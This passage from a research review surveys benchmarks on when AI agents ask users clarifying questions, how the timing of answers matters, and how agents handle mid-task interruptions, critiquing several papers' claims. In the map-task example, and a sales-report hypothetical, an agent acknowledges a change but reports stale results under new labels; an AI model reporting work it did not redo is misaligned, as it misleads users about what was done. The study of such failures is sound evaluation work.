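Ambiguity accounts for much of the difficulty. On precise questions, Doubao answered 71.4% correctly, DeepSeek 74.4% and Gemini 81.0%. Across the ten models with valid results in both conditions, the hint raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often with the hint but got two fewer of the 211 questions right, a difference that is surely due to chance. It passed more checkpoints (61.6%, up from 57.0%), so the extra questions helped it with individual steps but didn't help it complete more chains.

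Models that rarely ask can still ask good questions. Without the hint, Qwen3.6 Max asked only about 15 questions in the whole test, but about 95% of them targeted the real ambiguity. MiniMax M2.7 asked far more often, and 79% of its questions were on target. Agents noticed factual errors most easily, probably because a search for the "Land of Hajimi" finds no such country. They had more trouble with ambiguous entities and criteria, where a search returns a good answer to one interpretation.

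### Searching again instead of asking

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached. Agents that guessed after at most three searches were right 56.5% of the time. Those that searched more than three times without asking were right 51.9% of the time, and those that searched and then asked succeeded 93.4% of the time.

This doesn't show that extra searching makes an agent worse, because the agents chose when to continue and presumably did so at the harder points. The difference is also under five percentage points, and it is slightly reversed for MiniMax M2.7. But repeated searching clearly wasn't a good substitute for asking the user, which had a much larger advantage that appeared for every model. Agents succeeded about 37 percentage points more often when they asked than when they guessed, well above the 25-point break-even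 in the sales example. A user waiting for a search result could probably answer in under a minute. However, the researchers wrote each clue to single out the right answer, and a real user may remember less useful details.

### Queries with a misleading obvious answer

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. For each question, annotators chose an obscure target and a popular alternative that resembles it. They wrote the question using only features the two share and gave the target's distinctive features only to the simulated user.

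One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. Baseball fits this description, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which one side hits a puck down a long field and the other blocks it with wooden boards. The annotators revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking for clarification.

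The agent has up to ten rounds, in each of which it can search, ask or answer. The simulated user says only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Deng and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, and ran eight of them with different tools:

| Model | Can search | Can ask | Can search and ask | Has all the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
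| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |

When asking was optional, GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models, at 13.7%. Every model in the table did better when it could only ask than when it could also search. GPT-5 used about four of its ten rounds on average, so it wasn't running out of turns. The search results probably gave the agents a plausible candidate, so they didn't ask about it. This comparison is better evidence than DiscoBench that searching can keep agents from asking questions, because the researchers controlled which tools each agent had.

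In another experiment, on 50 of the questions, agents had to ask a minimum number of clarifying questions before they could answer. GPT-5 scored 14% to 20% with no minimum and 40% when it had to ask at least eight. The best results for DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 24% and 18%, up from 10% and 8%, while GPT-4o mini didn't improve. Each of the 50 questions counts for two percentage points, so only GPT-5's gain is clearly more than luck.

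Even 40% is far below what GPT-5 achieved with all the information, because an agent can ask many questions and learn little. In one failed run on the Hornussen question, the agent asked four questions and ran three searches, all about features of hockey, then answered "ice hockey". Yes-or-no replies also limit how much an agent can learn from each question. When the simulated user could answer freely, GPT-5's score rose to 25.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 7.6%.

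These scores exaggerate how badly an agent would serve ordinary users, because the popular answer is never right in this test. Most people who describe something that sounds like baseball do mean baseball. An agent that assumed the popular answer would score close to zero here, but in real use it might be right often enough that asking wouldn't be worthwhile.

### Research reports that answer a different question

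A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations, so the user may read pages before discovering a misunderstanding. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what people leave out of their queries. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and rephrased their queries when the answers disappointed them. Of the 176 final queries that contained information missing from the first version, 45% added limits such as a time period or population, 37% added precise terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer.

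Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from three existing sets of research questions and gave both versions to three agents. The agents' instructions did not mention that a query might be incomplete. A language model sorted the replies, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192. The table shows results for the vaguest queries, as ranges across the three sets. The last column is the relative drop in a score for how well the report met the original, complete request.

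| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% | 35.5–62.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% | 25.8–64.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% | 40.0–60.2% |

Only GPT-5.4 asked questions with any regularity. Some of its drop in score may come from runs where it stopped to ask, since those runs had no report to score. Leaving out limits or precise terms lowered quality more than leaving out preferences did.

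The citations remained about as accurate as before, so a user who checked them would find little wrong. One complete query asked about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsil surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Focusing on the lungs isn't a factual error, and someone who wanted a general overview might have been satisfied.

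In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mainly notice the more serious gaps, which would lower quality whatever the agent did next. The score also doesn't reflect the chance that the user corrects the assumption.

### Clarification, confirmation and requests that cannot be met

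So far the agent has needed to know what the user means. Chen and colleagues add two other reasons to contact the user:

- Clarification: several actions would work, and the agent can't tell which one the user wants. A user asks for their workout note as an email attachment, and there are two such notes.
- Infeasibility: no action meets the request. A user wants to forward an announcement to an address that doesn't exist, so the agent has to report the problem and get another address.
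- Confirmation: only one action is available and it would work, but the user should approve it first. A user asks the agent to order some things for his brother, and the money the brother sent doesn't match the total price.

Clarification, infeasible requests and confirmation each call for a different judgement. To ask for clarification, an agent has to recognise that nothing in the request favours one option. When a request is infeasible, it has to tell whether the obstacle is permanent or temporary, and avoid substituting something similar. To ask for confirmation, it has to stop even though nothing prevents it from continuing. The agents in UnderSpecBench were poor at stopping in this situation.

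AppWorld-UL contains 102 tasks of each kind, 306 in total, set in nine simulated apps modelled on services such as Amazon and Spotify. Another 210 tasks combine two or three kinds. To pass, an agent must leave the apps in the right state and must also have asked every question that the task requires. These are the success rates for agents that operate the apps by writing code:

| Model | Clarification | Infeasibility | Confirmation |
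|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.3% | 55.9% | 67.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.4% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.5% | 34.3% | 48.0% |

All five did worst at clarification, probably because the other situations come with a warning. The app returns an error when the agent tries to forward an email to the missing address, and in the shopping task the user mentions that his brother often forgets to list things. When there are two workout notes, the agent can attach either one without getting an error. In DiscoBench, too, factual errors are easier to notice than a second possible interpretation. The confirmation results may therefore overstate how often an agent would pause without being told what to look out for.

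On the combined tasks, Opus 4.7 succeeded 35.7% of the time. This is roughly the rate expected if failures were independent, because an agent that handles each situation 60% of the time would handle two in the same task about 36% of the time. Its overall score was 48.6% when it wrote code, but 27.3% in a harness where it called the apps' functions directly.

GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% overall. It completed 78.1% of the tasks when it received the user's answers at the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to tell it anything. Across models, agents in failed runs had asked about 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary.

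Some agents asked good questions but still failed, either because they forgot part of the original request after receiving an answer or because they asked several questions at once and matched a reply to the wrong one. These mismatches reduce the benefit of combining questions in one message.

### Inferring a need or asking about it

In *π-BENCH* (2026), an agent gets full credit for meeting a need that the user never mentioned. Five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each give the agent 20 tasks in sequence. Files stay in place between tasks, and a convention from one session, such as how to name files, may apply in a later one. The tasks contain 524 unstated needs.

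The agent either meets each need without being told, asks about it and gets the answer, or does neither, in which case the user has to volunteer the information. The proactivity score is the share of needs that the agent met or asked about. A separate completeness score is the number of checklist items that the finished work satisfies.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a client presentation, having chosen a format for a similar one three weeks earlier. Reusing that format saves the user from explaining it again, but if this client needs something different, the mistake may go unnoticed. The agent can avoid that mistake by asking, though the user then has to repeat an old instruction.

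The proactivity score can't show whether reusing the format or asking about it is better, because it gives both the same credit and doesn't penalize questions. An agent that was 80% sure of the format would expect 0.8 points from reusing it and a full point from asking, even though going ahead was the better choice at that level of confidence in the sales example. An agent could get a perfect score by asking about every need, including those the user explained the week before.

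AppWorld-UL has the opposite rule. An agent that attaches the right workout note without asking fails the task, because it skipped a required question. This makes sense when nothing in the apps reveals the user's choice, since a correct pick is then luck. In *π-BENCH*, the evidence is often in an earlier session or file, and finding it is part of doing the job well. Whether to infer or ask therefore depends on whether such evidence exists and how easily the user could undo a mistake. Confirmation is a special case. If the user accepted a higher price last month, an agent may have good reason to expect them to accept one again, but that isn't permission to spend the money now.

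The researchers tested nine models from late 2025 and early 2026:

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi K2.5 produced work almost as complete as GPT-5.4's, but its users had to raise more than half of their unstated needs themselves. Grading only the finished work would barely reveal that burden. The gap between completeness and proactivity was widest when agents prepared legal matters for handover to a colleague, where scores averaged 84.1% and 38.1%. Agents could draft the documents but left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up steps.

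GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus also needed relatively few turns per task, while Kimi K2.5 needed the most. The leading models therefore didn't score well by questioning the user at length, although an agent can ask several questions in one turn.

Part of their success came from remembering the user. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions on which a task depended, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points across three models. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points because the simulated user still supplied whatever was missing. People who switch to a new assistant without their history will probably have to answer more questions or correct more guesses until it has built a similar record.

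## Experiments on the timing of clarification

The value of an answer may depend on when the agent gets it. In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC published an experiment in which they gave agents a missing fact at fixed points in a task.

### A limit on what a late answer can be worth

They start from the value of information and assume that an answer can't help with work the agent has already committed to. Let VOI(0) be the value of the answer before the agent starts, and C(t) the share of its actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact. The value left at time t is then limited by

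VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

In the sales example, learning the right quarter was worth 18 minutes at the start, before subtracting the 15 minutes the question takes. Suppose the agent has now taken 20 actions, 10 of which depended on the quarter. C is 0.5, so the answer is worth at most 9 minutes and the question is no longer worth asking. By contrast, no action depends on the report's recipients until the agent sends the email, so C stays at zero and a question about them can keep its full value until then.

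Gulati and colleagues use this reasoning to predict how quickly each kind of answer loses value. Answers about goals and context should lose value quickly, because almost every later action depends on them. Answers about inputs should lose value gradually, because only some steps use the data and the agent may find the right source by itself. Learning about a constraint late could even do harm, if the agent damages good work while trying to comply.

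The bound treats past actions as permanent, but an agent can recalculate a spreadsheet or rewrite a function. The definition of C also gives odd results early in a task. If the agent's first action depends on the missing fact, C is already 1 and the bound treats the answer as worthless, even though nearly all of the task remains. Defining C as a share of the whole task's work would make more sense. Gulati and colleagues' experiment shows how fast an answer loses value, but it doesn't test the bound because they never measure C.

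### How the experiment worked

The experiment used 84 LHAW tasks with incomplete instructions: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. The models, all from late 2025, were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for 6,048 runs in total. The model had the full instructions in one condition and never learned the missing fact in another. In the other five, it received the fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions.

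The usual number of actions is the average across that model's three fully specified runs on the same task. If these took 20 actions on average, the 30% message arrives after action 6. The message is worded like something a user might write, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent has no ask tool, so the timing doesn't depend on whether it notices that information is missing. The message only supplies missing information and, unlike some interruptions, never reverses an earlier instruction.

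Many of these tasks are short. MCP-Atlas runs took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% message arrives after the first or second action. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% messages both arrive after the first action.

### Results by type of information

The table gives pass@3. A pair is one model on one task.

| Source and missing information | Pairs | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
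|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Context | 5 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
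| Constraint | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Context | 12 | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 65 | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Input | 50 | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Constraint | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Timing had the clearest effect on MCP-Atlas tasks when the missing information was the goal. An agent that learned the goal after 10% of the usual actions did almost as well as one with full instructions, but by 70% the information no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Agents that learned early that this meant CSV produced it from the start. When told at 50%, two of three models had already built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. When told at 90%, all three had already finished in the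 wrong format.

If we apply the 25-point break-even from the sales example, a question about the goal is worth asking on MCP-Atlas 10% of the way through a task, when the answer adds 38 points, but not at 30%, when it adds 10. On SWE-Bench Pro, the answer still adds 25 points at 90%. Late answers may help more in software repair because an agent can rewrite a function once it knows what the user wanted.

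Results on TheAgentCompany provide little evidence about timing. Even with full instructions, agents succeeded on at most 29% of pairs, and on none when the removed detail was a constraint, so an answer could hardly improve their results, no matter when it came. MCP-Atlas has the same problem with constraints, since agents with full instructions did no better than agents that never learned the missing rule.

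### Do the headline claims hold?

The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict the claim in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that delaying any type of clarification past the midpoint makes agents do worse than if they had never asked. Agents that received the information at 90% did better than agents that never received it, by 12 to 25 points across all four types. On MCP-Atlas, the largest shortfall at 90% was 8 points, for inputs, which is about two of the 28 pairs. Clarifying goals late neither helped nor hurt there. In the results section, they also write that earlier is always better and that there is no sharp cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

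The benefit of late answers on SWE-Bench Pro may be overstated. Some of its tasks usually took a single action, so the "10%" and "90%" messages both arrived after action 1. Gulati and colleagues kept these tasks in the averages. Agents told at 10% also did better than agents with full instructions for three of the four types, which can't be due to the information alone. The researchers suggest chance, or that a separate message is more noticeable than the same detail in a long prompt. If a message also prompts an agent to recheck its work, some of the gain would come from the rechecking rather than the information. Sending some agents an irrelevant message would have tested this.

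The abstract's contrast between goals and inputs is also weaker than it seems. According to the abstract, clarifying goals loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task, while clarifying inputs keeps its value until about halfway. But on MCP-Atlas, missing inputs lowered success by 24 points, and supplying them at 30% or 50% of the task recovered only three of those points, or about one pair. Missing goals lowered success by 40 points, and supplying them at 30% recovered 10, so goals kept a larger share of their value at that point than inputs did. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying the goal at 30% recovered nearly all the lost success.

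Gulati and colleagues also looked for the latest point at which an answer gave a statistically significant improvement. They found one only for missing goals and constraints in outcome-critical tasks, where every attempt had failed without the detail, and it was 30% for both. For inputs, answers gave no significant improvement at any point tested, even 10%, so the claim that inputs stay useful until halfway has no statistical support. But with so few pairs, the lack of a significant effect after 30% doesn't show that later answers are worthless.

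The number of pairs is uncertain. Three models on 30 tasks make 90 pairs for TheAgentCompany, but the table has 130. For SWE-Bench Pro, it has 88, when only 54 are possible. The researchers say they counted each pair under one type of information, but they may have counted tasks with two missing details twice. For MCP-Atlas, the table has only 74 of 144 possible pairs because the researchers dropped every pair with a failed run in any required condition. If failures were more common on certain tasks, the remaining pairs could be unrepresentative.

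In LHAW, Pu and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 87% to 100% of the MCP-Atlas tasks when given full instructions. In Gulati and colleagues' timing experiment, the same three models and DeepSeek succeeded on only 57% of the input tasks and 12% of the constraint tasks. Something other than missing information evidently caused many of these failures. One possible reason is that Gulati and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers as repeatable as possible, which makes it less likely to succeed on a second or third attempt.

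They argue that the effects of timing come mainly from the tasks, not the models, because different models had similar patterns of success. The patterns were most similar on TheAgentCompany, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87, compared with 0.34 to 0.67 across all three sources. But the patterns would also be similar if the same tasks were hard for every model, whatever the timing. That explanation is more likely for TheAgentCompany, where timing barely affected success.

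### Wasted work

A late answer can also waste work in runs that eventually succeed. Gulati and colleagues looked at the actions the agent took before the message and counted those whose effects did not appear in the fully specified run. The table gives this count as a share of all actions before the message for TheAgentCompany and MCP-Atlas, and as a raw number for SWE-Bench Pro.

| Agent told at | TheAgentCompany | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
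|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 0.7 actions |
| 30% | 9.6% | 39.7% | 4.3 actions |
| 50% | 13.7% | 49.2% | 5.0 actions |
| 70% | 17.6% | 52.6% | 8.3 actions |
| 90% | 21.7% | 52.9% | 10.4 actions |

The number of wasted actions grows faster than the percentage wasted, because a later message means the percentage applies to more actions. In a 30-action task on TheAgentCompany, about two of the 15 actions before a message at the 50% point would be wasted, compared with about six of the 27 before a message at the 90% point.

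These figures are upper limits. An agent that doesn't know which database table contains the customers will list several tables before it finds the right one. Those actions count as waste because a fully informed agent would have skipped them, but they also helped the agent find the missing information. Some of the 38% on MCP-Atlas at the 10% point is probably ordinary variation, since it covers only the first action or two, and even fully specified runs don't all begin the same way.

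The measure shows a steadier effect of delay than the success rates do, and it rises on all three sources. But it covers only the agent's work. If the user's time is worth much more than the agent's, wasting six actions may be better than interrupting the user, provided the agent can still correct the result.

### When agents ask by themselves

In a separate part of the study, GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each ran 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany with an ask tool. A simulated user supplied the missing detail whenever a model asked. The sessions covered only seven underlying tasks. The prompt repeated LHAW's warning about missing information and its instruction to ask, so the ask rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

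| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Questions in total | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 89 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 23 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | 0 | – |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no current model asks within the best window for any type of information. That fits the results for goals, if the best time to ask is the first 10% of the task. It doesn't fit the results for inputs, because the paper's window for those runs to about 50% of the task, and both models that asked did so by then on average. They also call Sonnet 4.5's timing reasonable for inputs.

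Even for goals, the comparison is weak, because the 10% window comes from MCP-Atlas, while the agents asked their questions on TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information made no clear difference. The timing of questions in the free sessions is also given as a percentage of that session's length, whereas the injection points are percentages of the usual length of a fully specified run. A question after 10 of 20 actions in a free session counts as 50%, but if the agent usually needs 12 actions with full instructions, the same question would count as 83% in the injection experiment.

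Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking because it asked in 52% of sessions. But every task had a missing detail and the prompt told agents to ask, so the rate alone doesn't show that the questions were unnecessary. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often with fewer questions, and they suggest that question quality may matter more than quantity. They sensibly treat this as a hypothesis, since the difference is eight sessions and the two models differ in many other ways.

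### Later evidence on timing

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the forced-injection experiment with newer models. The closest comparison is in *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test based on paid software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Agents received incomplete requests for new software and could question a simulated client. One workflow required the agent to finish its questions before writing code, while the other let it alternate between asking and coding.

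| Model | No questions | Questions during coding | Questions before coding | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Each figure is the share of 100 tasks on which the software passed every test. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven only when the agent could ask throughout. Agents that asked during coding also gave less accurate answers when the researchers quizzed them about the requirements. Li and colleagues think these agents may have confused assumptions they had dropped with the client's current wishes.

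This is stronger evidence for asking early than the MCP-Atlas curves, because the difference is large and appears in both models. But the agents could choose what to ask in both ways of working, so they may have asked fewer or worse questions once they had started coding. Timing would then explain only part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Luna still did far better with questions during coding than with none, which again contradicts the idea that late clarification is worse than never asking.

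An agent that asks questions before coding can still explore the available material first. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the client's files before and between their questions. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the gaps when it couldn't explore the databases. The best time for many questions may therefore be after the agent has read the available material and before it builds anything. Human freelancers seem to work similarly. Of the requirements that were missing from the first request but came up later in the original Upwork conversations, 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

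*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gives a further reason to ask before the first edit. In 47 coding runs, the step that contributed most to failure came a median of 28% of the way through, and in 35 of them it came at or before the first edit. In that step the agent was usually reading a file, after which it presumably settled on a wrong interpretation. A median of six steps later, the run could no longer be recovered. Missing instructions did not necessarily cause these failures, but they suggest that an agent can be committed to a wrong approach before it has changed anything.

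The effect of late information also varies between newer models. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced changes at nine different times during programming tasks and counted how often an agent succeeded both with and without the change. GPT-6 Astra scored 20 points lower when changes came at the last three times than at the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 15 points lower, while GLM-5.3 Flash scored three points higher. Agents also got credit if they finished before a scheduled change, so the scores for late changes may be too high. Most of the changes affected code, tools or evidence rather than filling a gap in the instructions. On tasks that revealed a hidden requirement partway through, 13 of 17 systems scored zero and the best, Fable 5.1, scored 16%.

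## Tests in which the user interrupts a running task

In the timing experiments, the researchers chose which of the agent's actions a message would follow. Users of real products have less control, because a model reads new text only when the harness next sends it a prompt. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the APIs of closed models don't allow text to be inserted while the model is reasoning, so a harness has to hold a user's message until the next prompt or cancel the work in progress.

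### Queued messages, stops and rollbacks

Suppose the sales agent is adding up regional totals when the user types "leave out the returns". In nanocode, a small coding agent, such a message joins the current task if the model takes another step and otherwise becomes the next task. The *Interactive mode* page for a variant of the Pi coding agent describes two kinds of queued message. A steering message reaches the model after the current tool call and cancels any calls still waiting, while a follow-up message waits until the agent has finished all its work.

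"Leave out the returns" should be a steering message, because the agent would otherwise build charts on the wrong totals. "Also save a PDF copy" can wait. A steering message doesn't stop a tool call already in progress, so if that call emails the report, the agent reads the correction after the report has gone out.

A stop works faster because it abandons the current turn. In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts the model mid-response so that the user can type again, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code cheatsheet*. In Devin, Cognition's coding agent, Ctrl+C first clears any half-written message, and the user has to press it again to cancel the task, according to Cognition's *Keyboard shortcuts* page. In minacode, another small agent, the harness withdraws the user's message if the agent hasn't responded yet. If the agent has already written something or run a tool, the harness keeps that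 work and marks the turn as interrupted.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its changes, so some harnesses also offer a rollback to an earlier state. Pressing Esc twice in Claude Code opens a menu for this. In the Claude Agent SDK, according to Anthropic's *File checkpointing* page, the harness copies each file before Claude changes it with the editing tools, and every prompt that starts a turn becomes a checkpoint. Rewinding deletes the files Claude has created since the checkpoint and restores the ones it has changed. Anthropic warns that rewinding can't undo changes Claude made to files through shell commands.

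This kind of rewind restores the files but leaves the conversation unchanged. The conversation still contains the model's record of the undone edits, so the model may continue as if they were still there unless somebody mentions the rollback.

In an example from *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a user changes a coding agent's plan while the model is still processing the code. The server that runs the model must hold back any output from the abandoned plan, but it can reuse its processing of the code because the new plan needs that too. An interrupted agent must likewise decide which of its earlier work to keep and which to discard.

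### How InterruptBench works

In *When Users Change Their Mind* (April 2026), Zou, Miao and colleagues introduced InterruptBench, which tests how well agents handle user interruptions while working on websites. It uses 165 tasks from an existing set called WebArena-Lite. The agent clicks and types on a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, the shop's management system or a map, with a default limit of 30 calls to the model.

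Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They used three kinds of message, illustrated here with the sales report:

- addition: the message supplies a missing detail ("only the northern region, please")
- revision: the message corrects a mistake ("sorry, I meant the second quarter")
- retraction: the message removes an extra condition ("never mind the one-page limit")

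The opening request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the original grader still works.

The agent first carries out the opening request to the end without interruption. The researchers then replay this run up to a set point, by default 60% of its actions, insert the user's message, and let the agent continue. If the first run took 15 actions, the message arrives after action 9. The first run also serves as the comparison, and the grader judges it against the final request even though the agent never saw the message in that run.

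Zou and colleagues measure success within k actions after the message. If τᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message before it succeeds on task i, and N is the number of tasks, then

SR(k) = (number of tasks with τᵢ ≤ k) / N

For example, if an agent completes three of four tasks, taking 3, 8 and 14 further actions, its success rate is 25% within five actions, 50% within ten and 75% within thirty. The measure therefore reflects both how quickly an agent adapts and whether it eventually succeeds.

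The six models all date from 2025. The table gives their results for additions. A task is "rescued" if the agent failed without the message and succeeded with it, and "spoiled" if the reverse happened.

| Model | Success within 10 actions | Within 30 actions | Rescued | Spoiled | Succeeded both times | Failed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 50% | 55% | 70 | 1 | 21 | 73 |
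| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 40% | 44% | 55 | 4 | 18 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 33% | 38% | 52 | 3 | 11 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | – | 30% | 35 | 5 | 14 | 111 |
| Qwen3 | – | 26% | 32 | 2 | 12 | 119 |
| Mistral Large 3 | – | 23% | 27 | 5 | 9 | 124 |

Agents that recovered usually did so within about ten actions, and twenty more actions added only four to five points for the Claude models. Messages rarely did harm. Opus failed only one of the 22 tasks with the message that it could do without the message. Mistral Large 3 failed five of 14, but a few of these failures could be due to chance, since an agent won't always succeed twice on the same task.

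### What the gains from a message mean

Opus ended up with a similar success rate for all three kinds of message, but its success without the message varied greatly:

| Message | Success without it | Success with it | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 70 | 1 |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 86 | 1 |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 41 | 6 |

(In the captions for revisions and retractions, Zou and colleagues swap the labels for rescued and spoiled tasks, so that the message would seem to have spoiled 86 tasks. Their own success curves rule this out, because agents that never received a correction almost always failed.)

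Part of the gain comes from the design of the test, since each message contains something the researchers considered essential. Some messages turned out not to be essential, though. Opus succeeded on 50 retraction tasks without the message, probably because the extra condition often made no difference to the answer. Retractions still cut Opus's average run from about 20 actions to 12.

The more serious gap is that Zou and colleagues report no runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start. Opus failed both with and without the message on 73 to 75 tasks of each kind. Some of these tasks may be too hard for it even without an interruption. The results show that agents often use a new message well, but not how much worse an interrupted agent does than one given clear instructions from the start.

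In another experiment, the opening request had several kinds of flaw, and the agent received up to three messages that fixed them:

| Model | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
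| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's score dropped after the third message because later updates interfered with earlier ones. The drop is a single task out of 165, so it is weak evidence. More notably, DeepSeek and Mistral gained little from a message that was supposed to contain necessary information, while the Claude models gained five to eight points from it.

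When the user's message added to the task, interrupted and uninterrupted runs differed by at most one action on average. Models wrote more text in the interrupted runs, from 38 extra tokens per run for Qwen3 to about 1,700 for Haiku. Haiku and Sonnet wrote much more on tasks they failed both with and without the message, presumably because they kept replanning without success.

Zou and colleagues write that weaker models need extra effort to rescue a task, and cite 6.67 additional actions for Haiku. But in their table, that figure is for Haiku's three spoiled tasks. On its 52 rescued tasks, Haiku took 2.31 fewer actions than without the message, which contradicts the claim.

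They also varied when the message arrived and concluded that smaller models cope worse with late messages. But the table lists identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at the 40%, 60% and 80% points, and for Qwen3 and Mistral at 80%. Some of these results were probably copied by mistake, so the claim lacks reliable support.

### Acknowledging a change but reporting the old route

One of the map tasks shows how an agent can accept a message and still get the answer wrong. The user asks how much longer it takes to walk to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh than to drive. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the journey should start from Randyland, elsewhere in the city.

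In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the new starting point but leaves the old one in the "From" field, so the map still shows travel times from downtown and the agent reports the difference between those. In the successful run, the agent changes the field to Randyland, has the map recalculate both routes, and then compares the times.

The old starting point was stored in the agent's plan, the web form and the calculated times, so the agent had to update all three. The sales agent would face the same problem if the user wrote "leave out the returns". It could change the heading to "excluding returns" but forget to recalculate the totals, which would be worse than ignoring the message because readers would believe the totals excluded returns.

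An outdated assumption can remain in more places in a long task. InterruptBench probably understates this difficulty, because uninterrupted runs of its addition tasks averaged only 11 to 15 actions, while a long-horizon task takes dozens or hundreds.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

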